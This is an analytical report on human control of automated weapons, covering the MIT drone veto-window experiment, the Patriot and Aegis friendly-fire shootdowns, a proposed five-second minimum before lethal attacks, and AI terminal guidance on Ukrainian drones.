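Mitchell and colleagues at MIT tested a veto window in a simulated attack on enemy air defences, in work for the aircraft maker Boeing. Twelve people took part, nine of them serving air force officers or members of an officer training programme. Each supervised four drones that had 19 targets to destroy in 30 minutes. The drones flew their routes automatically, but had to arm and fire at each target within a short time slot.

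The researchers assigned three people to each of four kinds of display:

| Mode | What the software did | Who armed and fired | Level on the 1978 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed targets and times in a table | Operator | 1 |
| Timeline | Showed the same information as coloured bars | Operator | 2 |
| Recommendation | Also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested which deadlines to delay | Operator | 4 |
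| Veto | Showed the timeline, then armed and fired by itself | Software, unless the operator stopped it | 6 |

In the veto mode, a box appeared beside a drone's timeline up to 30 seconds before the drone armed or fired. The box named the target and counted down the seconds. It was yellow for arming and red for firing. The operator could cancel the action by clicking the box.

After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each operator did two sessions. One had seven unexpected changes to the plan, such as a new target or a drone that had to return to base, and the other had 13, some within a minute of each other. When a change removed a target from the list, a red message and a sound announced it, and the operator had to make sure that no drone attacked that target. Operators had to connect a clear order in one window with a countdown in another, but they didn't have to recognize that a label was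 wrong, as the drone operator did with the crane.

Waiting times were shortest in the veto mode. The difference from the manual mode was statistically significant (p = 0.022), while the differences from the recommendation mode (p = 0.053) and the timeline mode (p = 0.078) just missed the usual cut-off of 0.05. Part of this advantage came from how waiting was defined. A drone that was ready to fire but had no order to do so counted as waiting, and in the veto mode the software fired without an order.

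In the session with heavy replanning, people in the veto mode also scored significantly higher than those in the recommendation mode (p = 0.032), but not significantly higher than those in the manual or timeline modes. In the easier session, the four modes did not differ significantly. The veto mode's advantage over the recommendation mode is due more to the recommendations than to the veto. The highlighted busy periods led people to keep asking for later deadlines and to try to perfect the whole schedule, while drones that needed immediate attention had to wait.

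People in the veto mode understood the current situation better, probably because they had fewer buttons to press and more time to watch the map, but they were no better at anticipating what would happen next. They also answered messages about as slowly as people in the manual mode, which suggests that keeping up with the automation took effort.

### Eight wrongful strikes

According to the report's summary, the veto mode performed best on several measures but had "a greater number of catastrophic events" in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. This result is very weak evidence that veto windows make operators complacent, though later writers have used it that way.

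There were only eight wrongful strikes in the whole experiment. In each mode, three people had nominally five chances each to make this mistake, or 15 per mode. The difference between modes had a p-value of 0.878, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 88% of the time if the mode made no difference. The report also concludes that the manual mode was the worst, although operators in that mode had to order every shot themselves. With so few strikes, the experiment could not have detected even a doubling of the risk, so its results don't rule out that the veto mode is more dangerous.

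Workload is a better-supported explanation. Seven of the eight strikes happened in the session with heavy replanning and the other in the easier session, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.034).

In the veto mode, people correctly stopped an attack 13 times, but used the countdown box for only five of these. In the other eight cases, they deleted the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a sign that people understood the problem and were not just clicking on boxes. Those eight vetoes also did not depend on the countdown box and could have come before it appeared.

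The scoring may also have favoured the veto mode. The penalty for a wrongful strike was 45 points, the same as the value of an average target. In the rule for choosing a default, this sets M / W at about one, which favours acting on silence whenever the target is more likely right than wrong. A commander who thinks bombing friendly troops is 20 times worse than missing a radar would have to score the sessions differently, and might rank the modes differently.

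Cummings and Mitchell revisited the same experiment in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* and suggested that the people in the veto mode showed automation bias. They acknowledged that the difference in wrongful strikes was not significant, and concluded that veto systems may not be feasible where releasing a weapon by mistake would have very serious consequences. The conclusion is reasonable, but the seriousness of those consequences supports it much better than the eight strikes do.

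In the experiment, some overloaded participants concentrated on fewer drones and neglected the others. One of them left a drone circling for more than seven minutes but kept two others on schedule, and did better than someone who tried to manage all four and missed six targets. Neglecting a drone is sensible if it then does nothing, but in a veto system it carries on to its next target and fires, so the operator has to keep watching even the drones they can no longer manage.

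### Consent compared with exception

The MIT experiment cannot show whether approval or a veto works better, because it did not include an approval mode. Mitchell and colleagues left out level 5 because they considered it similar to the modes they tested. Cummings and Mitchell later treated the recommendation mode as the closest match to management by consent, but its recommendations were about delaying deadlines, and it did not give operators proposed shots to approve or reject.

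In 2002, Heath Ruff and colleagues directly compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception, with people supervising one, two or four simulated drones. Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the study says that management by consent gave better performance and situation awareness than the other two, although people did not always find it less work.

A second experiment by Ruff's group in 2004 found no significant difference between consent and exception, probably because people used the veto system as an approval system. When the software announced what it was about to do, they usually did it themselves before the time ran out, so the default rarely took effect and the two modes had little chance to differ. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these people may not have trusted the software's advice, or may not have been evaluating it properly. Anyone who carries out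 the action immediately also gives up the remaining time for checking it.

Ruff's group then varied the time limit with four drones. Shorter limits increased workload and worsened performance, as the veto-window model would predict. There was still no difference between consent and exception.

Requiring a person's approval before automation acts can also fail. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them new instructions. In each descent, either the instructions contained incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was about to carry them out in the wrong way. The pilots could refuse, but they often failed to detect these conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They missed conflicts most often when the automation did more than they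 expected.

These professionals used a system that could not proceed without their consent, so their silence did no harm. They failed because they consented without understanding what they were agreeing to. In the model's terms, d was low, and changing the default would not raise it. A drone operator who doesn't recognise the crane will press "approve" in a system that requires consent and let the countdown run in a system that gives limited time to veto.

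Habit can have the same effect. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a system in which armed drones proposed plans that the operator could accept, reject or replace. The proposals were usually right, and operators got used to accepting them automatically. As a result, they attacked more things that were not targets at higher levels of automation.

Approval also takes more work. In the MIT simulation, arming and firing at 19 targets required up to 38 commands in half an hour, or one every 47 seconds, on top of replanning. If the operator falls behind, targets escape. An air force that wants one person to control more drones will therefore be tempted to use a veto instead, even where the consequences favour approval.

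A compromise would be to require approval for some actions and use a veto for others, but operators could confuse the two. In the experiments that Ruff and Calhoun summarise, people performed better when two related tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Some of their errors happened because they were mistaken about what the automation was set to do. With weapons, the dangerous error would be for an operator to ignore a countdown, believing that the system will not act without approval.

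### The five-second proposal

In 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The group's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, would apply this minimum by default to attacks on people and on platforms such as ships or vehicles when time is not critical. Viteznik argues that the Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is too vague, because an officer can meet it by approving a recommendation after barely reading it.

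The proposal would not cover systems that shoot down incoming rockets, shells and missiles, some of which have only milliseconds to react. Commanders could waive the minimum window when they had an operational need. The armed forces could require longer windows where civilians are nearby or the target is hard to identify.

The lower limit comes mainly from research on drivers who take back control from an automated car. According to ARI, drivers need at least about three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness, and they gain a useful amount more with up to about seven seconds. Five seconds is in the middle of that range. But the same evidence could justify a higher figure. According to Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness, and an operator who has been watching another drone is distracted in much the same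 way.

Driving is also an easier test in some respects. The driver looks directly at the road, and an alarm signals when to intervene. The drone operator sees symbols and a picture that the software has already interpreted, and gets no alarm when the software is wrong. The driver's seven seconds cover noticing and understanding the traffic, while the operator also has to doubt the software, decide to overrule it and get a command through the link.

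With the original values in the veto-window model, a five-second window gives a 7% chance of stopping a wrongful attack. If the picture is so clear that the median response takes only three seconds, the chance rises to 57%. Five seconds might therefore be enough to recognise a bus in the open, but not to discover that a building has become a school. ARI describes the five-second minimum only as a floor that keeps judgement possible, and acknowledges that it would not have solved the problem of a Patriot crew that had less than ten seconds before shooting down a British Tornado.

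The argument for an upper limit on the window, T, is weaker. ARI cites research in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made it significantly harder for soldiers to tell friend from enemy. Old information is harmful, but an operator who takes ten seconds to think can watch a picture that keeps updating. The finding is therefore a reason to reduce L, the delay in the link, but not to keep T below ten seconds.

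ARI itself raises the main objection, which is that American forces could lose if they have to wait five seconds while Chinese or Russian weapons fire at machine speed. It answers that American systems already work with communication delays, and that even fast air defences leave a few seconds for people to intervene. For many targets, the wait would indeed matter little. The aircraft in the warship example is a little over two minutes away when the radar detects it, so five seconds would use less than 4% of the available time. For a missile that appears over the horizon 20 seconds away, it would use a quarter, but the proposal exempts incoming missiles.

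The exemptions resolve the objection about speed but create a different problem. With incoming weapons and urgent cases exempt, the rule mostly covers attacks that can wait. A drone circling a parked truck could wait for minutes, long enough for someone to check a map or call another unit. Five seconds is far too little for such targets, and designers might treat the legal minimum as the normal setting.

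The proposal would also time each recommendation separately. If four arrive together, all four attacks can go ahead five seconds later, leaving a single operator little more than a second to consider each. Setting a minimum time per operator would prevent this by requiring the system to hold back each recommendation until the operator has dealt with the previous one.

The proposal also doesn't specify what happens if the operator does nothing. A five-second minimum would stop operators in an approval system from pressing the button by reflex, but in a veto system the drone could fire after five seconds without a response, and the attack would comply with the rule even if the operator had left the room.

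## Air defence systems with automatic modes: Patriot, Aegis and close-in guns

The five-second proposal exempts weapons that shoot down incoming missiles and shells. Armed forces have had such weapons with automatic modes for more than 40 years, and accidents involving them are some of the best evidence of how people behave when working with a machine that is ready to fire.

Air defence systems have automatic modes because missiles arrive quickly and an operator cannot check a whole salvo one missile at a time. A missile that comes over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship at 900 metres a second arrives in 28 seconds, and a gun that can hit it only in the last two kilometres has about two seconds to do it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on the Patriot air defence system since the late 1970s, accepts both reasons in *Patriot Wars* (2017),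 although he is a stern critic of how the US Army has used automation.

### Switching from manual to automatic

Patriot defends against aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects, its software classifies them, and a crew in a van sees them as symbols on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, so it meets the Pentagon's definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. An operator can still abort the missile in flight.

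The crew switches modes at the battery, but Army policy and commanders' orders largely determine which mode is used. The launchers have a separate setting, standby or ready, and a battery in automatic mode can't fire until at least one launcher is ready. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing. Once it is on, operators have few chances to influence what the software does and only seconds to veto it.

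Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and weapons, and covers everything from detecting a target to destroying it. It can run automatically in certain circumstances, according to Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), which catalogues 28 air defence systems. Rules of engagement, which navies seldom publish, govern when a crew may use the automatic mode. In both Aegis shootdowns described below, the captain decided to fire.

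Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. Its crew can operate it manually or switch it to automatic, in which case it finds, tracks and fires at targets by itself. Bode and Watts give a response time of about six seconds from detection to engagement for several comparable close-in systems. Under the veto-window model's original values, an operator with six seconds would stop about 14% of wrongful shots, so the crew's most important decision is whether to switch the gun to automatic.

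Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, also filters its targets. Its software predicts where each rocket will land, so the battery can ignore those heading for open ground. Published descriptions differ on whether an operator approves each interception or only supervises, but the operator has little time either way, since towns next to Gaza get about 15 seconds' warning. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have suggested that Phalanx and Iron Dome pose no problem of human control, presumably because their usual targets carry no people. That reason would not cover Patriot and Aegis, which also engage crewed aircraft.

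### A mode designed for nuclear war

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once a person authorised Safeguard to start, its computers controlled the engagement. This was reasonable because no friendly aircraft fly that high and a missed warhead could destroy a city. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many aircraft fly and tracks are easier to confuse.

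Hawley took part in studies of Patriot before the Army introduced it in January 1984. The studies suggested that the automatic software was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use it.

In 1991 Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because these engagements are too fast and complex for people to control directly. Official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scuds aimed at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those aimed at Israel, but according to Bode and Watts, a congressional report put its success rate below 9%. Anecdotal reports also described near misses with friendly aircraft.

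The Army nevertheless returned from the war convinced that the automatic mode worked, and it then reduced the training and experience of its crews. If the congressional figure is right, that confidence was based largely on interceptions that never happened. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode. More than a decade later, a specialist who had investigated the 2003 shootdowns told him that the paper had predicted all of it.

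### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and descending towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

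*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, states that the Patriot crew launched the missile. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence. Neither account names the mode the battery was in, so some doubt remains. But both describe a crew that chose to fire, which means that people approved the shot rather than merely failing to veto it.

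The inquiry listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes. "Autonomous" meant that the battery was working without a direct link to battalion headquarters, not that it fired without a decision by its crew. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

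Accounts differ widely on how long the Patriot crew had to decide about the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute. Cummings says the crew had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and the article behind the five-second proposal gives less than ten seconds from detection to impact. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a similar figure as an example of how quickly crews must decide about ballistic missiles, but the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

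Hawley's ten seconds can hardly be the time from detection to impact. The Tornado was about 5.5 kilometres up when the missile hit it. A missile averaging one kilometre a second would take at least 5.5 seconds to climb that far, leaving less than five for the crew and the software to detect the aircraft, classify it, challenge it, decide and launch. Ten seconds may be how long the crew took, or how long they had after the symbol appeared, but Hawley does not explain the figure. The word "veto" also does not fit a crew that launched the missile. The inquiry's figure of one minute is the best estimate of the time available, because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, and shared information with the American investigators.

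Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore have given the crew better evidence as well as more time to consider it.

The crew had strong reasons not to wait. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a missile that homes in on radars threatens the crew as well as the equipment. Their training had covered generic threats but included little on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

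The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also very broad. They were based on flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply, and allowed for the many types of missile in use around the world. A Tornado descending to land met these criteria. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

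An IFF reply would have prevented the mistake. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted signal, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the cockpit displays did not show. The battery could check Mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1. McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that this left the battery with a single source of identification. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a cause, but they may have made no difference if the power fault had disabled both signals.

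A missing IFF reply was weak evidence that a track was hostile. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, so if IFF had failed on one in a thousand, about 41 friendly flights would have sent no reply. Patriot batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles in that time.

### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. A battery in automatic mode then could not fire until someone set a launcher to ready. This step was supposed to give people a second look at the target.

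Pilots were already wary of Patriot. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported that, a few days after the first shootdown, an American F-16 pilot fired at and disabled a Patriot battery that was preparing to fire at the aircraft. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy F/A-18 pilot, wrote in his last e-mail home that avoiding American Patriots was one of the main challenges.

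On 2 April, White was flying back to an aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its command centre. Seconds later, a second battery also reported one and decided that the battery itself was the target. The two reports made everyone more confident, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

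According to Hawley, the tactical director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Under the standby rule, the director's routine order to prepare also gave the system permission to fire, and it fired as soon as a launcher was ready. Two missiles destroyed the F/A-18 and killed White.

The Washington Post reported that the command centre had ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's wording, as quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten news story, is closer to Hawley's version. It says that the command centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that soldiers broke the procedures for obtaining that status. On this evidence, someone removed the last barrier to an automatic launch, but nobody approved the shot itself or stopped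 the missiles afterwards.

There was little time to abort the missiles. White's father said they hit within ten seconds of White seeing them launch, so the ten-second figure some writers give for the Tornado would fit this case better. An Army board still recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this recommendation relied on hindsight. Central Command later announced that it would not punish anyone.

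What the batteries had detected is also uncertain. Central Command concluded that they had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. Hawley later wrote that electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track, and that the interceptor flew towards it, searched for a target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, studying the track would not have revealed a friendly aircraft, because the aircraft had not produced it. The second battery's report may also have been very weak evidence, since interference can affect two radars at once.

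### Why crews trusted the system

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight of the other nine as successes and one as a probable success, and called Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success.

The board attributed the shootdowns partly to the number of friendly flights. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot units in the region had tracked all 41,000 sorties once, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. An error rate of less than one in a million could then produce two shootdowns. Most crews would never see such an error, so it is hard to keep them alert for one. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute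 of panic".

Vane asked Hawley's team to find out how the Army had got into this position. The team read the inquiries' reports, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. According to Hawley, the trouble began when designers automated most of the work without establishing which tasks they were leaving to the operators or whether people could do them. Tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix this problem, and operators' training never covered it.

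Patriot crews trained largely on drills they could pass by following a routine, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

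Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its settings. The Tornado shootdown supports this, because the crew apparently had to approve the shot and did so mistakenly. It also weakens Hawley's argument that the shootdowns followed from switching Patriot to automatic, which fits the F/A-18 shootdown much better. Hawley had predicted such accidents and may have been inclined to see both as confirmation, but the Army's board and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training and the trust in the software.

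### What changed afterwards

The quickest change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Missiles often arrive too fast to get permission in time, so in Hawley's view the change removed Patriot from combat. The batteries fired no more missiles during the invasion, and luckily Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for them to intercept. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

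The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to Mode 4, which had already performed poorly in exercises. The Army updated the software and tested a larger command centre at battalion level, because two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to training and taught crews to question the software's classifications. The RAF's reviewing commander recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and changing the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of IFF failure.

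The results were mixed. In a 2006 test of the new software and command centre, Hawley's team found that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". In 2017 Hawley wrote that such errors still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they were really proficient.

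### The USS Vincennes

Operators can also make a fatal mistake when the information on their screens is correct. On 3 July 1988 the American Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. A year earlier, the captain of the frigate Stark had held fire against an Iraqi jet, which then hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. The Navy had since given captains more freedom to shoot.

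The crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. They sent several radio warnings and got no answer, probably because the pilot was not monitoring those channels. Someone then told the captain that the aircraft was descending, although the Aegis display showed it climbing. Bode and Watts trace this error to a change in track numbers. The system had automatically given the Airbus a new number, and the old one now belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked up the old number would have found a descending aircraft. A senior air defence officer could have caught the mistake by checking the display, but did not. The captain fired four minutes after the Airbus first appeared on the radar.

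According to the passages of the official investigation that Bode and Watts quote, Aegis performed as designed but could not determine what type of aircraft it was tracking, which was a matter for human judgement. The crew misread a correct altitude. Some accounts claim that Aegis had identified an airliner and the crew overruled it, but the system had made no such identification. The Vincennes is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion, though some writers use it as one.

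Saying that Aegis "performed as designed" is a weak defence, because a system designed this way can give one aircraft's number to another without alerting its operators. The Navy spent seven years researching the human factors in the accident and changed the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error.

The nearby frigate Sides did not have Aegis but received the same radar data as the Vincennes through a link. Its crew had a similar amount of time, and its captain correctly held fire because the aircraft did not behave like a combat aircraft. The ship's specialists recognised the civilian identification code at almost the same moment the Vincennes fired.

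### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the Navy released its investigation of another Aegis shootdown. A year earlier, the cruiser Gettysburg had been defending an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. Its crew shot down an American F/A-18F that was about to land on the carrier, mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. The ship fired a second missile at another F/A-18F and missed by one or two aircraft lengths, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

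The causes resemble those of the Tornado shootdown. The ship's IFF equipment, which would have identified the jets, was not working, and the people on watch did not know this. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of its group.

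But the captain decided to fire, and investigators judged that decision wrong given the information available to the ship. They also reported that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The Navy found that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and has spent more than $55 million to correct faults in Aegis. It also introduced 15 training measures.

The 2026 war with Iran has produced less evidence about automatic modes than it first appeared to. Early reports blamed Kuwaiti air defences for shooting down three American F-15Es on 2 March, but later ones point to a Kuwaiti fighter, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. Defense Daily's commentary *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* blames the lack of a shared picture of the airspace and argues that the Kuwaitis followed their procedures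 correctly. On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of another US aircraft's "incorrect targeting", according to Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). If these accounts are right, other aircraft caused all four losses, rather than automatic ground batteries.

Air defences also failed to stop a real attacker. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026), which campaigns for better missile defences, reports that an Iranian F-5 flew below Patriot's radar coverage and bombed an American camp in Kuwait. No mode would have helped, because neither the software nor the crew can engage an aircraft that the radar doesn't detect.

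### Has human control become meaningless?

Bode and Watts argue that human control over air defence has become "meaningless" because the systems are too fast, complex and demanding for operators to really deliberate, and because each round of automation has left people with a little less to decide. They believe that the 89 or more militaries with such systems have come to accept this small human role as normal without openly discussing it, and that this undermines United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

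Bode and Watts discuss the Ukrainian airliner that an Iranian air defence crew shot down over Tehran in January 2020. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and could not reach their superiors. Iran said the crew had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts infer that the launcher was probably in manual mode, because its software would not have confused two things that fly so differently.

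| Shootdown | Who or what fired | What a check might have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian Airbus, 1988 | The captain decided | The display showed the aircraft climbing |
| British Tornado, 2003 | The crew, on the best evidence | The track would probably soon have changed category |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | The software, after an order to ready the launchers | The batteries were in automatic mode |
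| Ukrainian airliner, 2020 | Probably the crew | The aircraft had an airliner's speed and height and was on a civil route |
| US Navy F/A-18F, 2024 | The captain decided | The IFF equipment was not working |

In four of the five cases, people probably made the decision to fire, which supports Bode and Watts's claim that having a person decide guarantees very little. But operators could have made a difference, since each crew could have checked something that would have given them a reason to hold fire, and the captain of the Sides did hold fire. The obstacles were time pressure, fear of attack, poor training and faulty equipment, and navies and armies can at least improve the training and equipment.

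Bode and Watts examined incidents in which a system had shot down the wrong aircraft. These cases cannot show how often human control works, because when an operator rejects a false alarm, no aircraft is shot down and no inquiry follows.

Successful interceptions are no better as evidence that human supervision works. Patriot's nine interceptions in 2003 show that the radar, software and missiles worked, but not that anyone would have noticed a mistake. The share of false alarms that crews reject would settle the question, but armed forces seldom publish it.

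Bode and Watts's argument about gradual erosion fits Patriot, whose operators went from controlling engagements to supervising them as the Army added software over 25 years. But the Air Force reversed part of this shift within days in 2003. Their claim about what militaries now accept as normal is harder to support, because the catalogue relies largely on manufacturers' advertising, official fact sheets and press reports, and, as they acknowledge, militaries may not use a system's automatic mode.

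Little control over each shot can also be a reasonable choice. Slides about Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) discuss why crews would still use the automatic mode if the radar has problems. They estimate that missing a missile could kill thousands of people, while hitting a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If a missed missile would kill 100 times as many people as a mistaken shot, the battery should fire without an answer from the operator unless the track is at least 99% likely to be false. But the estimate of thousands of deaths assumes something like a chemical warhead. If a missile would kill 20 people and a mistake would kill two, the threshold falls to 91%. With thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, the probability that a track is false could well exceed that.

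The case for automatic fire is strongest for close-in guns when only missiles are likely to come within range. A person can do almost nothing in six seconds, but can keep the gun switched off while friendly aircraft are nearby.

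## Deciding in advance: weapons that act after the last chance to intervene

A crew that keeps its close-in gun switched off has made a decision before any target appears. Many other weapons also require a decision in advance. A person chooses what to attack and starts the weapon, which then finishes the attack when nobody can call it back. The risk depends on what the person specified (an object, a class of objects or a condition), how long that choice has to stay right, and what could change in the meantime.

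### A drone that has lost its link

Much of the fighting in Ukraine involves first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots fly into their targets by watching video from an onboard camera. Both sides protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres, so pilots often lose control in the last few seconds. Guidance software can now steer the drone the rest of the way.

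*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a widely used drone guidance system called the VGI-9. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and locks the system onto it. The software then steers the drone to the chosen point. As long as the link holds, the pilot can make small corrections, for example towards the thinnest armour on a tank. A similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100. One of its algorithms follows the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

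A VGI-9 pilot who runs into jamming before lock-on can set the drone to hold its height, speed and direction, so that it crosses the jammed area without attacking anything. If the link fails after lock-on, the drone still attacks.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes such an attack near the Russian border. Jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones from reaching a warehouse where a Russian drone team was thought to be hiding. A pilot and a navigator then sent a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. They compared the building with a digital map, agreed it was the right one, and released the drone. It lost its link on the way down but still hit the wall. It remained unclear whether anyone was inside.

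Once a drone has locked onto a target, its pilot can abort the attack only while the radio works. In a test of software by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, a pilot twice let a drone dive at a moving car and took back control just before impact. But the software is meant for attacks in which the radio fails.

NORDA's first modules could take over from the pilot 400 metres from the target. By summer 2025 that distance had grown to 2,000 metres. At an illustrative speed of 25 metres a second, the flight after the takeover lasts 80 seconds instead of 16. The pilot also sees less detail when locking on. On a high-definition camera with a 90-degree view, a truck six metres long is about 14 pixels wide at 400 metres and only three at 2,000. A narrower lens would show more, but with any given camera, locking on from further away means deciding earlier and from a poorer picture.

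In those 80 seconds, the truck could stop beside a bus, or its crew could climb out and surrender. The software could also lose the truck and follow another vehicle. The NORDA test hardly examined this risk, because the car drove slowly, in daylight, with no other traffic.

### What the hit rates measure

According to CSIS, guidance software raises the success rate of drone attacks from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Several people from Ukrainian units and companies confirmed these figures. Highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without the software, so they gain much less from it than beginners do.

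Other figures are similar but come largely from people with an interest in them. DroneXL (2026) reports an autonomous hit rate of more than 70% for the drones from Schmidt's venture. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) reports that developers claimed 80%, while frontline commanders described mixed results. Technicians told The New York Times that drones with AI tend to be less accurate than those flown by skilled pilots. They may well be right when a good pilot has a clear signal, which is when the software has least to offer.

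None of these rates measures how often pilots chose the right target. If pilots locked 100 drones onto the wrong vehicle, 15 would hit it at a 15% success rate and 75 at a 75% rate. Better guidance makes a drone more likely to hit the selected target, whether or not it is the right one, so mistakes at lock-on matter more than they did when most drones missed.

The software is also spreading to larger drones. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that fixed-wing drones with AI targeting began large-scale attacks on Russian supply convoys in spring 2026, up to about 150 miles beyond the front. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, judged that by mid-2026 Russian jamming had not kept pace.

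Long-range drones are also becoming more autonomous. In early 2025, operators still manually flew most of the final approach of the Lyutyi, a drone that attacks Russian oil refineries. By June 2026, the Ukrainian ministry was describing drones that switch from manual to autonomous control at this stage, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). If the link is down by then, a person may have last seen the target in the satellite pictures used to plan the mission.

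### A sight that picks the moment

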